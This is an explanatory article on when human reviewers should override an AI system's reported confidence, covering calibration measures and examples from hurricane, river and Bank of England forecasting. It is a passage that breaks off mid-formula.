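# When human review should override an AI system's self-reported confidence

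## What does a confidence figure claim, and what can a reviewer override?

Many automated systems attach a confidence figure to each output, which may be a percentage or a phrase such as "very likely", to indicate the probability that the output is right. Programs that sort images or sounds into categories produce these figures as part of their calculation, and language models can give them in words when a user asks. Suppose a program examines a chest X-ray and reports "no pneumonia" with 90% confidence. The doctor on duty can send the patient home or order a further test, and she can read the film herself first. Her choice depends on what she can justifiably assume from the 90%.

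One such decision came up in a Chicago murder case. The company ShotSpotter, since renamed SoundThinking, places microphones in American cities, classifies loud sounds by algorithm and employs people to review the recordings. The Associated Press reported in *ShotSpotter Document Reveals Key Human Role in Gunshot Tech* that the algorithm classed one sound as a firecracker with 98% confidence, and a reviewer quickly relabelled it a gunshot. The company said the reviewer made the change within a minute of detection, according to a press report quoted in SoundThinking's *Motion for Leave to File Surreply* (2022). Prosecutors used the company's data in charging a man, who spent nearly a year in jail before a judge dismissed the case for insufficient evidence. The dismissal did not settle what the sound was, so the reviewer may have corrected an error or made one. Because a single case seldom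 shows which, statisticians and forecasters judge confidence figures over many cases.

### Calibration and discrimination

Predictive uncertainty is the range of outcomes still possible, with their probabilities, given everything the forecaster or system knows. Self-reported confidence is the probability or verbal certainty that a system attaches to its own output. The reported figure can misstate the uncertainty. Even a figure that is correct given what the system knows can be wrong for a reviewer who knows more. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, give the example of a doctor who has cared for a patient for years and so has information that no medical AI system has. Her probability can differ from the system's without either having made a mistake.

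Calibration is agreement between stated probability and observed frequency. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it this way: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, 80 should be right. In symbols, perfect calibration means that

$$P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid \hat{P}=p)=p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1},$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the system's answer, $Y$ the true answer and $\hat{P}$ the reported confidence. A system is overconfident if its figures exceed the share of outputs that prove right, and underconfident if they fall short of it. One wrong answer at 90% is no evidence of overconfidence, since a calibrated system gets one in ten of those wrong.

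Calibration alone does not help a reviewer choose what to check. Suppose a system gets 750 of 1,000 outputs right and reports 75% confidence in every one, which is its base rate, or overall share of right outputs. The system is perfectly calibrated, but its figures give a reviewer with time for 500 checks no reason to pick one output over another. If she chooses at random, she will find about 125 of the 250 errors, even if a check always exposes an error. Now suppose the system reports 95% on 500 outputs, of which 475 are right, and 55% on the other 500, of which 275 are right. It is still calibrated, but the reviewer can now check the 500 outputs at 55% and find 225 errors.

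The system has gained discrimination, which is how well a confidence figure separates right outputs from wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. Weather services call calibration "reliability". They call the ability to separate cases "resolution" when they start from the forecasts and "discrimination" when they start from the outcomes. A forecast that always repeats the long-run frequency has no resolution, according to JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide by an international working group of weather-forecast verifiers.

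The distinction matters because only calibration is easy to repair. Zhu and Ebert, of the American and Australian weather centres, point out that a statistical correction can in principle always restore calibration but cannot improve resolution. If a doctor learns that results the program rates at 90% are right only 75% of the time, she can read every 90 as a 75, but she still won't know which patients have a wrong result. In *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026), recalibration cut a small language model's average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.181 to between 0.014 and 0.032 without changing its answers.

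### A worked example

Suppose 100 outputs each carry a confidence of 90%, and 75 of them prove right. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability $x_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, where the outcome is 1 if the output is right and 0 if it is wrong:

$$BS=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. Each right output contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so the score is (75 × 0.01 + 25 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.21. If the system had reported 75% confidence for all 100 outputs, each right output would have contributed 0.0625 and each wrong one 0.5625, for a score of 0.1875.

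The difference, 0.0225, is the square of the 15-point gap between 90% and 75%. It is also the reliability term in a standard split of the Brier score, which JWGFVR gives as a reliability term, minus a resolution term, plus a term for how variable the outcomes are. The resolution term here is zero because every output carries the same figure, and the remaining 0.1875 comes from the 75-to-25 mix of outcomes. Recalibration removes the 0.0225. To get below 0.1875, the system would have to give different figures to different cases, with higher figures for outputs that are more likely to be correct.

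In this example, reporting a single figure $q$ scores $(q-0.75)^2+0.1875$. The score is lowest, and therefore best, at 75%, and an underconfident 60% scores exactly as badly as 90%. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper when reporting the true probability gives the best expected score, and Kolassa's 2025 tutorial describes the Brier score as a very common rule of this kind. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Brier wanted a score that would not tempt weather forecasters to state anything other than what they believed. His version runs from 0 to 2, double today's values. In his illustration, it rained on three occasions out of ten. Forecasting the correct base rate of 30% each time would have scored 0.42, while the actual forecasts, which varied from case to case, scored 0.19.

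The shortfall from 90 to 75 is very unlikely to be bad luck if the 100 outputs are independent. The number right would usually fall within about three of 90, and 75 is five standard deviations below. With only 20 outputs on record, 15 right would also be 75%, but a perfectly calibrated system would do that badly or worse about 4% of the time. A reviewer who wants to reject a confidence figure because of the system's record therefore needs to know how many outputs the record contains.

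A reliability diagram plots the same information. It groups outputs into bins by reported confidence, then plots each bin's average confidence on the horizontal axis against the share that proved right on the vertical axis. With perfect calibration, every point lies on the diagonal. The 100 outputs form one point, at 0.90 across and 0.75 up, and its vertical distance below the diagonal is the overconfidence. Correcting the reported confidence to 75% moves the point left to the diagonal without changing its height. The Met Office, Britain's weather service, draws a separate diagram of this kind for each region and class of event in its long-range forecasts, and explains them to the public in *Reliability and sharpness diagrams*. A good diagram also gives the number of cases in each bin, since a point based on six outputs deserves little weight.

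Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. Guo and colleagues compute it as

$$ECE=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where $n$ is the number of outputs, $|B_m|$ the number in bin $m$, acc the share of that bin that proved right and conf its average reported confidence. It is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by how many outputs each bin holds. In the worked example there is one occupied bin, and the ECE is 0.15.

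These measures can rank the same systems differently. The table includes the two calibrated systems with 1,000 outputs and adds an overconfident one. The overconfident system ranks the cases in the same order as the 95%/55% system but reports 99% and 90%. The area under the ROC curve, a common measure of discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen right output has a higher confidence figure than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination, and 1 is perfect.

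| Confidence reported | Share right | Brier score | ECE | Area under ROC curve | Errors found in 500 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% on all outputs | 75% | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.50 | about 125 |
| 95% on half, 55% on half | 95% and 55% | 0.1475 | 0 | 0.77 | 225 |
| 99% on half, 90% on half | 95% and 55% | 0.2096 | 0.195 | 0.77 | 225 |

The overconfident system has the worst Brier score and the worst ECE in the table, but it is as good as the best system for choosing which 500 outputs to check. It becomes dangerous once someone sets a fixed cut-off. If every output at 90% or above passes unchecked, all 1,000 pass, including 250 errors. Conversely, *A Personalized Predictive Model that Jointly Optimizes Discrimination and Calibration* (2024) warns that the Brier score may favour a miscalibrated model with good discrimination over a better calibrated one with average discrimination, and recommends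 measuring the two properties separately. Developers often don't report calibration. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) cites a review that found reports of discrimination for 63% of prediction models, but reports of calibration for only 36%.

### Errors that cancel

The main weakness of ECE is that it averages the scores in each bin before comparing them with the observed frequency, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024) gives the example of a bin of cases whose true frequency is 0.5, where half have a score of 0.35 and half have 0.65. The average score is 0.5, so the ECE is zero, even though every score is off by 0.15. Narrower bins would expose this particular error by separating the two scores.

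In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) say they think people often mistake a calibrated figure for the true probability in an individual case. For example, a classifier gives everyone in a group a 60% risk of cancer, and 60% of them do have cancer. But the group is made up of two equal subgroups, one in which everyone has cancer and one in which 20% do. The classifier is calibrated, yet its figure is wrong by 40 points for every person. No choice of bins exposes this error. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) makes the same point about language models' answers.

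The remedy is to compute calibration within identifiable groups, such as patients in one age band or outputs on one subject. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues (2017) made this a formal requirement, now known as multicalibration, in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. Calibration is always relative to some grouping, and Nalisnick and colleagues describe the range. The weakest version puts all cases in one group, so a system can satisfy it by always reporting the base rate. The strongest treats each case as its own group, so the confidence figure must equal the true probability for that case.

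Even when calibration is measured separately for each group, the average can hide large errors within a group. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models, found that across 1,248 subgroup-level results, the error in the worst bin averaged 0.341, roughly five times the average ECE. Some of that gap is probably chance, since the worst of ten bins will often contain few cases. Even so, a reviewer who knows only a system's ECE cannot infer that its 90% confidence figures are reliable, either overall or for the kind of case she is reviewing.

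### Three things a reviewer can override

A reviewer who overrides a system may be rejecting its answer, its confidence figure, or the rule that lets the output pass unchecked. The reviewer needs different grounds for each.

To override the answer, a reviewer must think another answer is more probable, as the ShotSpotter reviewer did when she replaced "firecracker" with "gunshot". If the system's confidence figure is sound, it determines how strong her evidence must be. A confidence of 98% means odds of 49 to 1 in favor of the system's answer. If gunfire was the only alternative, a gunshot had to be more than 49 times as likely as a firecracker to produce what she heard before "gunshot" became the better answer. Only evidence that the algorithm had not already drawn from the same recording counts toward that ratio. If only 80% of the sounds classed as firecrackers at 98% confidence are firecrackers,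 the odds are 4 to 1, and the threshold falls from 49 to 4.

A reviewer may also accept the answer but reject the confidence figure. Suppose the hospital's records show that the X-ray program is right 75% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. "No pneumonia" is still the most probable answer, so the doctor has no reason to change it, but she does have reason to treat its probability as 75%. If the hospital sends patients home only when that probability is at least 85%, the patient stays for another test, even though the diagnosis on file is unchanged. The right threshold depends on how burdensome the checks are and how much harm errors cause.

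Some organisations don't let reviewers express uncertainty or correct the system's confidence figure. According to the Associated Press, ShotSpotter's operations document cites a request from the New York police to avoid alerts marked "probable gunfire", so reviewers had to choose between gunfire and non-gunfire. In June 2022 the company also stopped showing reviewers the algorithm's confidence rating, so they can still change the label but can no longer weigh or correct the rating.

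A reviewer can also override the rule that decides which outputs a person checks. Many review systems accept outputs above a set confidence and defer the rest to a person. A reviewer overrides this rule when she checks a case it let through or waives a check it required, and she can do either without having a view about the answer. Suppose a hospital installed a new X-ray machine last week, and every past check of the program's confidence figures used images from the old one. This is distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system now receives and those on which its developers trained or calibrated it. It gives her a reason to look at the program's outputs before she has any reason to disagree with them. The strictest possible rule sends every output to a person. SoundThinking states that ShotSpotter works this way, with a person reviewing every alert and the algorithms publishing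 nothing.

Records of overrides often mix these up or count only one of them. According to a 2021 company account, ShotSpotter's reviewers disagreed with the machine's classification about 10% of the time. That figure counts changed answers, but it doesn't measure how often reviewers kept a label they doubted or how often their changes were correct.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance is following a system's output when it is wrong and one's own judgement or a check would have done better. Under-reliance is rejecting a system's output when it is right. Researchers also call these misuse and disuse. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) use those terms in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* and connect them to miscalibration, with overconfident systems encouraging misuse and underconfident ones encouraging disuse. Only about a quarter of the participants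 in their experiment noticed without help that the confidence figures were too high or too low.

Following a wrong AI output is over-reliance only if the person's own judgement or an available check would have done better. A doctor who follows a wrong output when neither she nor any available test could have done better was unlucky, and calling her case over-reliance would suggest a remedy that does not exist. If a check would have caught the error, the case counts as over-reliance, but skipping the check may still have been sensible if checks take a lot of time or money and such errors are rare and mild.

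A reviewer can easily eliminate either failure by committing more of the other. In the worked example of 100 outputs, a reviewer who accepts everything lets through 25 wrong answers, and one who rejects everything throws away 75 right ones. An organisation that counts only the errors its reviewers let through will therefore see an improvement whenever they become more suspicious, even if they are no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

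## Who sets the stated uncertainty in operational forecasting, the calculation or the expert?

People who issue weather, river and economic forecasts often help set the uncertainty they publish, unlike a doctor who reads an AI system's "no pneumonia" with 90% confidence. Forecasting services divide this work between calculation and forecaster in very different ways. At one extreme, a formula fixes the width of the published range before the season starts, and the forecaster on duty cannot change it. At the other, a forecaster weighs the evidence and writes down a probability.

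The National Research Council's *Estimating and Validating Uncertainty* (2006), a review of American weather forecasting, calls an estimate subjective if it comes directly from human experts' judgement, and a probability forecast objective if it comes from statistical theory, measurements and model forecasts. Objective estimates still depend on human choices, because someone has to pick the model and decide which past forecasts to count.

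### The hurricane cone

The US National Hurricane Center draws a cone around the predicted track of each tropical storm. Its forecasters choose the track after comparing many models, but the width of the cone is calculated from past forecast errors. According to the center's *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone*, the cone encloses a series of circles along the track, at intervals from 12 to 120 hours ahead. Each circle is just large enough to contain two-thirds of the center's official forecast errors over the past five years.

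To size the 48-hour circle, for example, the center measures how far each official 48-hour forecast in those years was from the storm's actual position. It then finds the distance within which two-thirds of the errors fell. For the Atlantic in 2026, that distance is 62 nautical miles (115 km) at 48 hours and 200 nautical miles (370 km) at 120 hours. In the eastern and central North Pacific, where recent errors were smaller, the figures are 56 and 138 nautical miles.

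The size of the circles therefore depends on the ocean basin and how far ahead the forecast is, but not on the individual storm. If half the models predict that a storm will turn north and half predict that it will go west, its circles are the same size as those for a storm on which all the models agree. The cone can be well calibrated over many storms without distinguishing the predictable ones from the unpredictable ones, like the system that reported 75% confidence in every output. A forecaster who thinks a storm is unusually hard to predict can say so in the written discussion accompanying the forecast, but cannot widen the cone.

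Human skill does affect the width indirectly. The errors come from the official forecasts, which people make with the help of models, so the circles measure the combined performance of people and models. If the forecasters improve, later cones will be narrower.

The center has used this method since 2007 and is testing an alternative. Rhome (2026), in *Soliciting Comments on the Experimental Tropical Cyclone Track and Error Cone Graphics*, announced that an experimental cone would appear beside the operational one from about 15 May 2026, with public comments open until 30 November. A circle treats errors in a storm's speed and direction alike. The experimental method separates them into along-track error (how far the storm is ahead of or behind the forecast) and cross-track error (how far it is to the left or right). The center draws an ellipse at each forecast time, with axes based on the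 90th percentile of each error over the past five years.

The National Hurricane Center expects the storm's centre to remain within each ellipse 90% of the time, but the two percentiles do not guarantee this. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, a storm would be within both limits 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). An ellipse that just reached those limits would contain only about 74% of positions, because it would cut off the corners of the rectangle they form. The Hurricane Center may scale the axes to allow for this, and real errors may not be normal, so the 90% needs checking against actual storms. Either way, the experimental cone still takes its size from earlier storms.

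### Ensembles and their correction

To make the width depend on the current storm, forecasters need to know how predictable that storm is, and an ensemble can provide that information. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says that AI weather models run so quickly that forecasters may soon have thousands of possible outcomes for estimating uncertainty. The hurricane center uses AI models as guidance alongside conventional models, and its forecasters still make the official forecast.

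A weather ensemble runs a model many times from slightly different starting conditions, because nobody knows the exact state of the atmosphere. Some ensembles also vary the model itself. According to the National Research Council, the US weather service has run a global ensemble since 1993 and a short-range one since 2001. By 2006 the global ensemble had 15 members, or separate runs, and the short-range one had 21. With so few runs, the service could not rely on random variations to cover the important possibilities, so it looked for patterns in which small errors had recently grown. The forecast appears fairly certain if the members stay close together and less certain if they diverge. In the simplest calculation, if 7 of 21 members produce rain, the chance of rain is one in three.

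The ensemble's spread is often too narrow. Novak, Bright and Brennan (2008), in *Operational Forecaster Uncertainty Needs and Future Roles*, define underdispersion as a tendency for the actual weather to fall outside the range of the ensemble disproportionately often. In a perfectly calibrated ensemble of 21 members, the outcome is equally likely to take any of 22 places in the ranking, from below the lowest member to above the highest, so it should fall outside the range in 2 cases out of 22, or about 9% of the time. If it does so 25% of the time over a long record, the ensemble is underdispersive.

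One reason is that members of the same ensemble share many of the model's faults, and varying the starting conditions does not reveal errors common to every run. The short-range ensemble of 2007 used a grid with points 32 to 45 km apart, which Novak and colleagues say was too coarse to adequately represent features such as rain bands and thunderstorm systems.

Statisticians can correct both the average error and the spread if they have an archive of past forecasts and observations. Suppose a fruit grower needs to know the chance of frost tonight, and the ensemble has a mean of 3.0°C and a standard deviation of 1.0°C. If the possible temperatures follow a normal distribution, the chance of a temperature below zero is about 0.1%. A simple correction has four steps:

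1. Compare past ensemble means with observed temperatures. If the means were 0.5°C too warm on average, subtract 0.5°C from tonight's mean, which gives 2.5°C.
2. Measure the errors that remain after this correction. Suppose their standard deviation is 1.5°C, while the ensemble's typical standard deviation was only 1.0°C.
3. Multiply tonight's spread by 1.5, which gives a standard deviation of 1.5°C.
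4. Recalculate the chance of frost from the new mean and spread, then test the method on nights that played no part in the correction.

The chance of frost rises from 0.1% to about 5%, which may be enough for the grower to protect the trees. On another night with the same mean but an ensemble standard deviation of 2.0°C, the corrected standard deviation would be 3.0°C and the chance of frost would be about 20%. The hurricane cone cannot show this kind of difference between cases.

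A more general version assumes that the outcome $Y$ has the distribution

$$Y \sim N(a+b\,m,\; c+d\,s^2),$$

where $m$ is the ensemble mean and $s^2$ its variance. Statisticians choose the numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ that would have given the best probability forecasts in the past. In the frost example, $a=-0.5$, $b=1$, $c=0$ and $d=2.25$. If the archive shows that the ensemble's spread has had no relation to the size of its errors, $d$ will be close to zero and every night will get nearly the same width, as in the hurricane cone. The past record thus determines how much weight the current spread deserves.

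Under this arrangement, specialists choose the model, the correction method and the archive, and the calculation sets the uncertainty for each case. The correction is least reliable when the current weather differs from the archived weather. Novak and colleagues report that methods for correcting average errors perform worst when weather patterns change rapidly. More elaborate methods also perform poorly on rare, damaging events because the archive contains few of them. Forecasters then have the strongest reason to distrust the calculated uncertainty, but they also have few past cases to learn a better correction from.

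### How forecast managers saw ensembles in 2007

Novak and colleagues surveyed managers at the US National Weather Service in August and September 2007. Of the 399 people contacted, 237 replied, including 214 from local forecast offices, 16 from river forecast centers and 7 from national centers. The results describe the ensembles of that time and come from managers, although most of them were experienced forecasters.

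Nearly all respondents said their offices used more than one source of guidance on uncertainty. Respondents in the local offices and national centers complained most that the data were not available in the systems they used for daily work. Underdispersion ranked second among problems at the national centers and third at the local offices. Respondents from the river centers ranked uncalibrated probabilities first and underdispersion second.

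Some managers doubted that ensembles were better than comparing a few separate models, and said that damaging weather often fell at or beyond the edge of the ensemble's range. The choice of cases may partly explain this complaint. If a forecaster looks back only at extreme events, many of them will lie near the edge of even a perfectly calibrated ensemble, because they were unlikely beforehand. To show that the ensemble's spread is too narrow, the forecaster also has to count the occasions when it gave a small chance of extreme weather and none came.

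The managers disagreed most about whether people should edit ensemble output. Of the 105 who addressed the forecaster's role, 79 wanted forecasters to be significantly involved, and nearly all of those wanted them to explain uncertainty to users. Only about half of respondents thought forecasters should also modify the ensemble's output. Those who regarded a corrected ensemble as the final forecast tended to leave it alone, while those who used it as one piece of evidence were more inclined to adjust it. Managers were more comfortable leaving the output unchanged in forecasts further ahead.

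Those who favoured editing ensemble forecasts proposed that a forecaster could alter an important weather feature and run the model again, choose the most probable member, remove members that seemed wrong, or correct a known local error. Choosing one member discards the range of outcomes, and removing members usually narrows it. Suppose 2 of 20 members produce a severe snowstorm, and a forecaster removes one of those two because it misjudged the morning's weather. The stated chance of the storm falls from 10% to about 5%, or 1 in 19. The change may be right, but if the ensemble was already too narrow, the forecaster has made a known fault worse.

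### The Bank of England's fan charts

The Bank of England, which sets UK interest rates, also starts from past forecast errors when it estimates uncertainty. For almost three decades, it let its decision-makers change the resulting estimate.

From 1993 until early 1996, the Bank of England published a central forecast for inflation with a shaded band on either side. The distance from the centre to each edge was the average size of the Bank's forecast errors over the previous ten years. *The Inflation Report projections*, by Britton, Fisher and Whitley, explains that readers often mistook the edges for upper and lower limits, although inflation could normally be expected to fall within the band only slightly more than half the time. In February 1996 the Bank replaced the band with a fan chart, which shows how likely different outcomes are and widens as the forecast goes further ahead. The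 shading is darkest around the most likely outcome. The original fan covered 90% of the probability.

The Bank of England's *Assessing the MPC's fan charts* attributes the fan's shape to three judgements by the Monetary Policy Committee (MPC): the most likely path, the width of the fan, and whether it is symmetrical. For the width, staff started with forecast errors from the previous ten years, and the committee then considered whether uncertainty was greater or smaller than in that period. Britton and colleagues warn that forecasters are always tempted to think current uncertainty is unusually high, because unusual shocks are always occurring.

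The committee used the asymmetry, or skew, to show that inflation was more likely to miss the central forecast in one direction than the other. In 1997, for example, several British building societies became banks and gave their members windfall payments. The Bank thought people would spend only a small proportion in the first year, but saw a greater risk of higher spending than of lower spending.

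To turn such a risk into a fan, the staff used a model to calculate how an alternative assumption would change inflation, and the committee gave that alternative a probability weight. If the alternative would raise inflation by 2 percentage points and the committee gives it a weight of 20%, it adds 0.4 percentage points to the average forecast. The staff repeated the calculation for other important risks, and the total determined the gap between the average outcome, or mean, and the most likely outcome, or mode.

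The Bank drew the fan from a "two-piece normal" distribution, which joins two halves of bell curves with different spreads at the mode. If $\sigma_1$ is the spread below the mode and $\sigma_2$ the spread above it, then

$$\text{mean}-\text{mode}=\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,(\sigma_2-\sigma_1).$$

If the gap is 0.4 points and the spread below the mode is 1 point, the spread above must be about 1.5 points. The probability on each side is proportional to its spread, so the chance of inflation above the central forecast is about 60%. The committee has changed the stated uncertainty without changing the central forecast, which most readers look at first.

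Bernanke's later review, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024), reports that committee members seldom changed the fan chart's width but adjusted its skew more often. They could also leave earlier adjustments in place. Exante Data's *Who knew about the skew?* quotes an example from November 2022, when Deputy Governor Ramsden described a "historically large skew on the inflation fan chart" as the Bank's way of quantifying the risk of higher inflation.

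Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, wanted the Bank to drop the charts. In his recommendation, reproduced in Climate Econometrics' *The Bernanke Review Overview and Data*, he says they have "weak conceptual foundations" and add little useful information. He preferred publishing scenarios showing how the economy might develop under different assumptions. According to MNI's *Bernanke review tells BOE to shift to scenario analysis*, the Bank said it would accept all twelve of his recommendations.

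The Bank has kept the charts for now but removed the committee's adjustments. Dhami, Goldby and colleagues (2025), in *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times*, explain that the fans would show historical forecast errors, while the committee would describe the balance of risks in words. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), published in November, follows this approach, basing the width of the fans on forecast errors from 2004 to the second quarter of 2026 and no longer using the skew to express the committee's views.

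The report instead presents the committee's concerns as two scenarios. Inflation at the end of 2027 is 4.0% in the central projection, 5.5% in a scenario with higher energy prices, and 3.6% in one with weaker demand. The scenarios explain why inflation might differ from the central projection, but the report gives them no probabilities, so readers cannot combine them with the fan chart to work out how likely high inflation is.

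The fan now works much like the hurricane cone, and people still make choices that affect its width. The Bank excludes forecast errors from the pandemic because it considers that period exceptional. Those errors were unusually large, so excluding them almost certainly narrows the fan. The choice may be reasonable, but it assumes that nothing comparable will happen during the forecast period.

### The Federal Reserve's separate answers

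The US Federal Reserve publishes historical errors and current judgement side by side. Four times a year, the members of its Board of Governors and the presidents of its regional banks submit their own forecasts for economic growth, unemployment, inflation and interest rates. The staff calculate typical errors in government and private forecasts from the previous 20 years and use them to draw a band around the median forecast. The band would contain the outcome about 70% of the time if future errors resembled past ones.

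Each participant also says whether current uncertainty is higher than, lower than or broadly similar to the average over those 20 years, and whether the risks lie mainly on one side. The Federal Reserve publishes how many participants gave each answer, but the answers do not change the band. If nearly all of them say uncertainty is unusually high, readers learn that participants think the band is probably too narrow, but not by how much, because they are not asked for a number.

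### River forecasts

River forecasters often change the calculation itself. A typical system takes observed and predicted rainfall, estimates how much water the soil and snow will hold or release, and calculates how the runoff will move downstream. Forecasters can correct the rainfall data, change the model's estimate of soil moisture or snow, alter the timing of the flow, or shift the final forecast towards the latest reading from a river gauge.

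Forecasters often adjust a river model because its calculated level differs from the gauge reading. Suppose the river is half a metre higher than the model calculated. The rain gauges may have missed a local storm, or the soil may have been wetter than the model assumed. A forecaster can make the model match the current level by adding either rain or soil moisture, but the resulting forecasts will differ. The added rain will pass downstream once, while wetter soil will make the river rise more after every later shower. The forecaster's choice therefore affects the uncertainty in the forecast as well as the model's current level.

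The hydrologists Roman Krzysztofowicz and Ezio Todini have argued that forecasters should aim to state predictive uncertainty, which concerns the actual river and not just the outputs of a model. An ensemble of rainfall forecasts does not provide this on its own, because the river model would make errors even if it received perfect rainfall data. A forecaster can combine the two sources of uncertainty with

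$$p(h)=\int p(h\mid s)\,p(s)\,ds,$$

where $h$ is the actual river level and $s$ the level the model would calculate from the rain that falls. The term $p(s)$ contains the uncertainty about rainfall, and $p(h\mid s)$ describes how actual levels have differed from the model's calculations.

Suppose a town floods when the river reaches 5 metres. The model predicts a peak of 4 metres from half the rainfall forecasts and 5.2 metres from the other half, so counting model runs gives a 50% chance of flooding. In past cases when the model calculated a peak of about 4 metres from the rain that actually fell, the river reached 5 metres 10% of the time. When it calculated about 5.2 metres, the river reached 5 metres 60% of the time. The chance of flooding is therefore 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 35%.

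Manual changes complicate this correction because the historical errors have to come from forecasts made in the same way as today's. If forecasters adjusted the past forecasts but the archive contains only the automatic runs, it does not show the errors of the adjusted forecasts. Running the current model on old data does not solve the problem, since nobody can know exactly what a forecaster would have changed each day. A service can start saving both the automatic and the adjusted forecasts, but it may wait years for enough floods to measure their errors.

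### Probabilities of cyclone formation

Before a tropical cyclone exists, by contrast, the hurricane center's forecasters choose the probability themselves. They look for areas of disturbed weather that could develop, and give each one a probability of becoming a cyclone within two days and within seven days, in steps of 10 percentage points. They consult satellite images, conventional and AI models, and statistical aids, but no formula combines this evidence into the published number.

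This method lets a forecaster account for a detail that the models handle badly. She can also give two systems different probabilities when the models treat them alike, which the formula for the track cone does not allow. But two forecasters may give the same system different numbers, and neither can point to a calculation that shows which is right.

The steps of 10 points prevent forecasters from expressing the difference between a 12% chance and a 14% chance. But the steps also make the forecasts easy to check after several seasons, because the published values already form the bins of a reliability diagram.

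### Who is responsible for a misleading range?

The hurricane center is clearly responsible for the method behind its track cone, and anyone with the official forecasts and storm positions can check whether the cone's circles contain two-thirds of the errors. A forecaster is much harder to hold responsible for a cone that was too narrow for a particular storm, because she had no power to widen it. The fixed method also protects users from a forecaster who might widen every cone to avoid blame for a miss.

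An ensemble forecast involves more people, so if its probabilities prove wrong, the fault may lie with the model, the statistical correction or a forecaster's later edit. A service can separate these causes only if it saves the output from each stage. For river forecasts, it must also record which input or model setting the forecaster changed and why. Without these records, the service can't tell whether an adjustment helped, because the final forecast can be good despite a harmful adjustment or poor despite a useful one.

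The Bank of England's old fan charts combined several people's judgements in one published fan. Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, say that the charts "blurred past forecast errors and 'judgement'". Bernanke found that the staff recorded judgements added to the forecast, but committee members had no formal way to dissent from the forecast itself. An outsider could test the published fan, but could not readily tell whether a fault came from the historical calculation or the committee. An organisation that lets reviewers edit an AI system's confidence and saves only the final figure would have the same problem.

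The Bank of England's new arrangement makes the historical calculation easier to assess, and the Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) now examines its past forecasts in public. The Bank's judgements about risk are harder to test, because a statement that inflation might be higher than expected is compatible with almost any result. According to Dhami and colleagues, the minutes now give each committee member space to explain their views on policy, which makes members answerable for their interest-rate decisions but does not provide a probability forecast from each member to score. Responsibility for the forecast itself is still disputed, and *Reactions to the Bernanke Review from Bank of England watchers* (Aikman and Barwell, 2026) describes a debate over whether the staff should be responsible for it instead of the committee.

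The Federal Reserve's method shows which judgement came from its participants, but "higher uncertainty", like a verbal warning, is hard to score. The hurricane center's formation forecasts are easier to score because each gives a definite probability. The published text also ends with the forecaster's name, but unless she records her reasons, a colleague cannot tell which evidence led her to 20% instead of 40%.

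## Do experts' adjustments improve the forecast and its stated uncertainty?

A forecaster who adjusts a model's output can improve the central forecast, the single value most users look at, while making the stated uncertainty around it less accurate, or the reverse. Suppose a model predicts inflation of 3%, with an 80% chance that it will be between 1% and 5%. An economist raises the forecast to 4% and, because she is confident in her reasons, narrows the range to between 3.5% and 4.5%. Inflation turns out to be 4.8%. Her central forecast was closer than the model's, but the outcome fell outside her range and inside the model's. One miss is little evidence, but if this keeps happening, her users are getting better central forecasts and worse probabilities.

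Most of the evidence concerns the central forecast, which researchers can test with fewer cases.

### Formation forecasts at the hurricane center

Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center themselves choose the probability that a cyclone will form, so their forecasts directly test how well people state uncertainty. In *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season*, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) checked the 664 formation forecasts the center issued for the Atlantic in 2025. The two-day probabilities were generally well calibrated, although cyclones formed slightly more often than forecast when the stated probability was 70% to 90%. The seven-day probabilities were too low between 10% and 30% and better calibrated above that.

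In the eastern Pacific, where the center issued 721 formation forecasts, the two-day probabilities were again generally well calibrated, but the seven-day probabilities were too low across most of the probability scale. The seven-day forecasts were also too low in both oceans over the three seasons from 2023 to 2025, so the bias is not limited to one year. The center extended these forecasts from five days to seven only in 2023, which may be why forecasters have not yet corrected the bias, although a consistent bias is fairly easy to correct.

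The 664 forecasts provide less evidence than their number suggests, because many of them share the same outcome. The center updates its outlook every six hours, so a disturbance that stays on the map for five days receives 20 forecasts. Cangialosi and colleagues also do not compare the forecasters' probabilities with calculated ones for the same disturbances, so their results show that experts can state well-calibrated probabilities two days ahead, but not that the experts did better than a calculation would have.

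### The Bank of England's fan charts against quantile regression

The Bank of England's old fan charts, whose width and skew its policy committee could adjust, have faced a statistical competitor. Aikman and colleagues compared them with quantile regressions. An ordinary regression estimates the average outcome under present conditions. A quantile regression estimates a chosen point in the range of outcomes, such as the level that inflation has a 90% chance of staying below. Repeating the estimate for several points reveals the shape of the whole distribution, as the Bank of England's *Beyond point estimates* explains. In symbols,

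$$Q_\tau(y_{t+h}\mid x_t)=\alpha_\tau+\beta_\tau' x_t,$$

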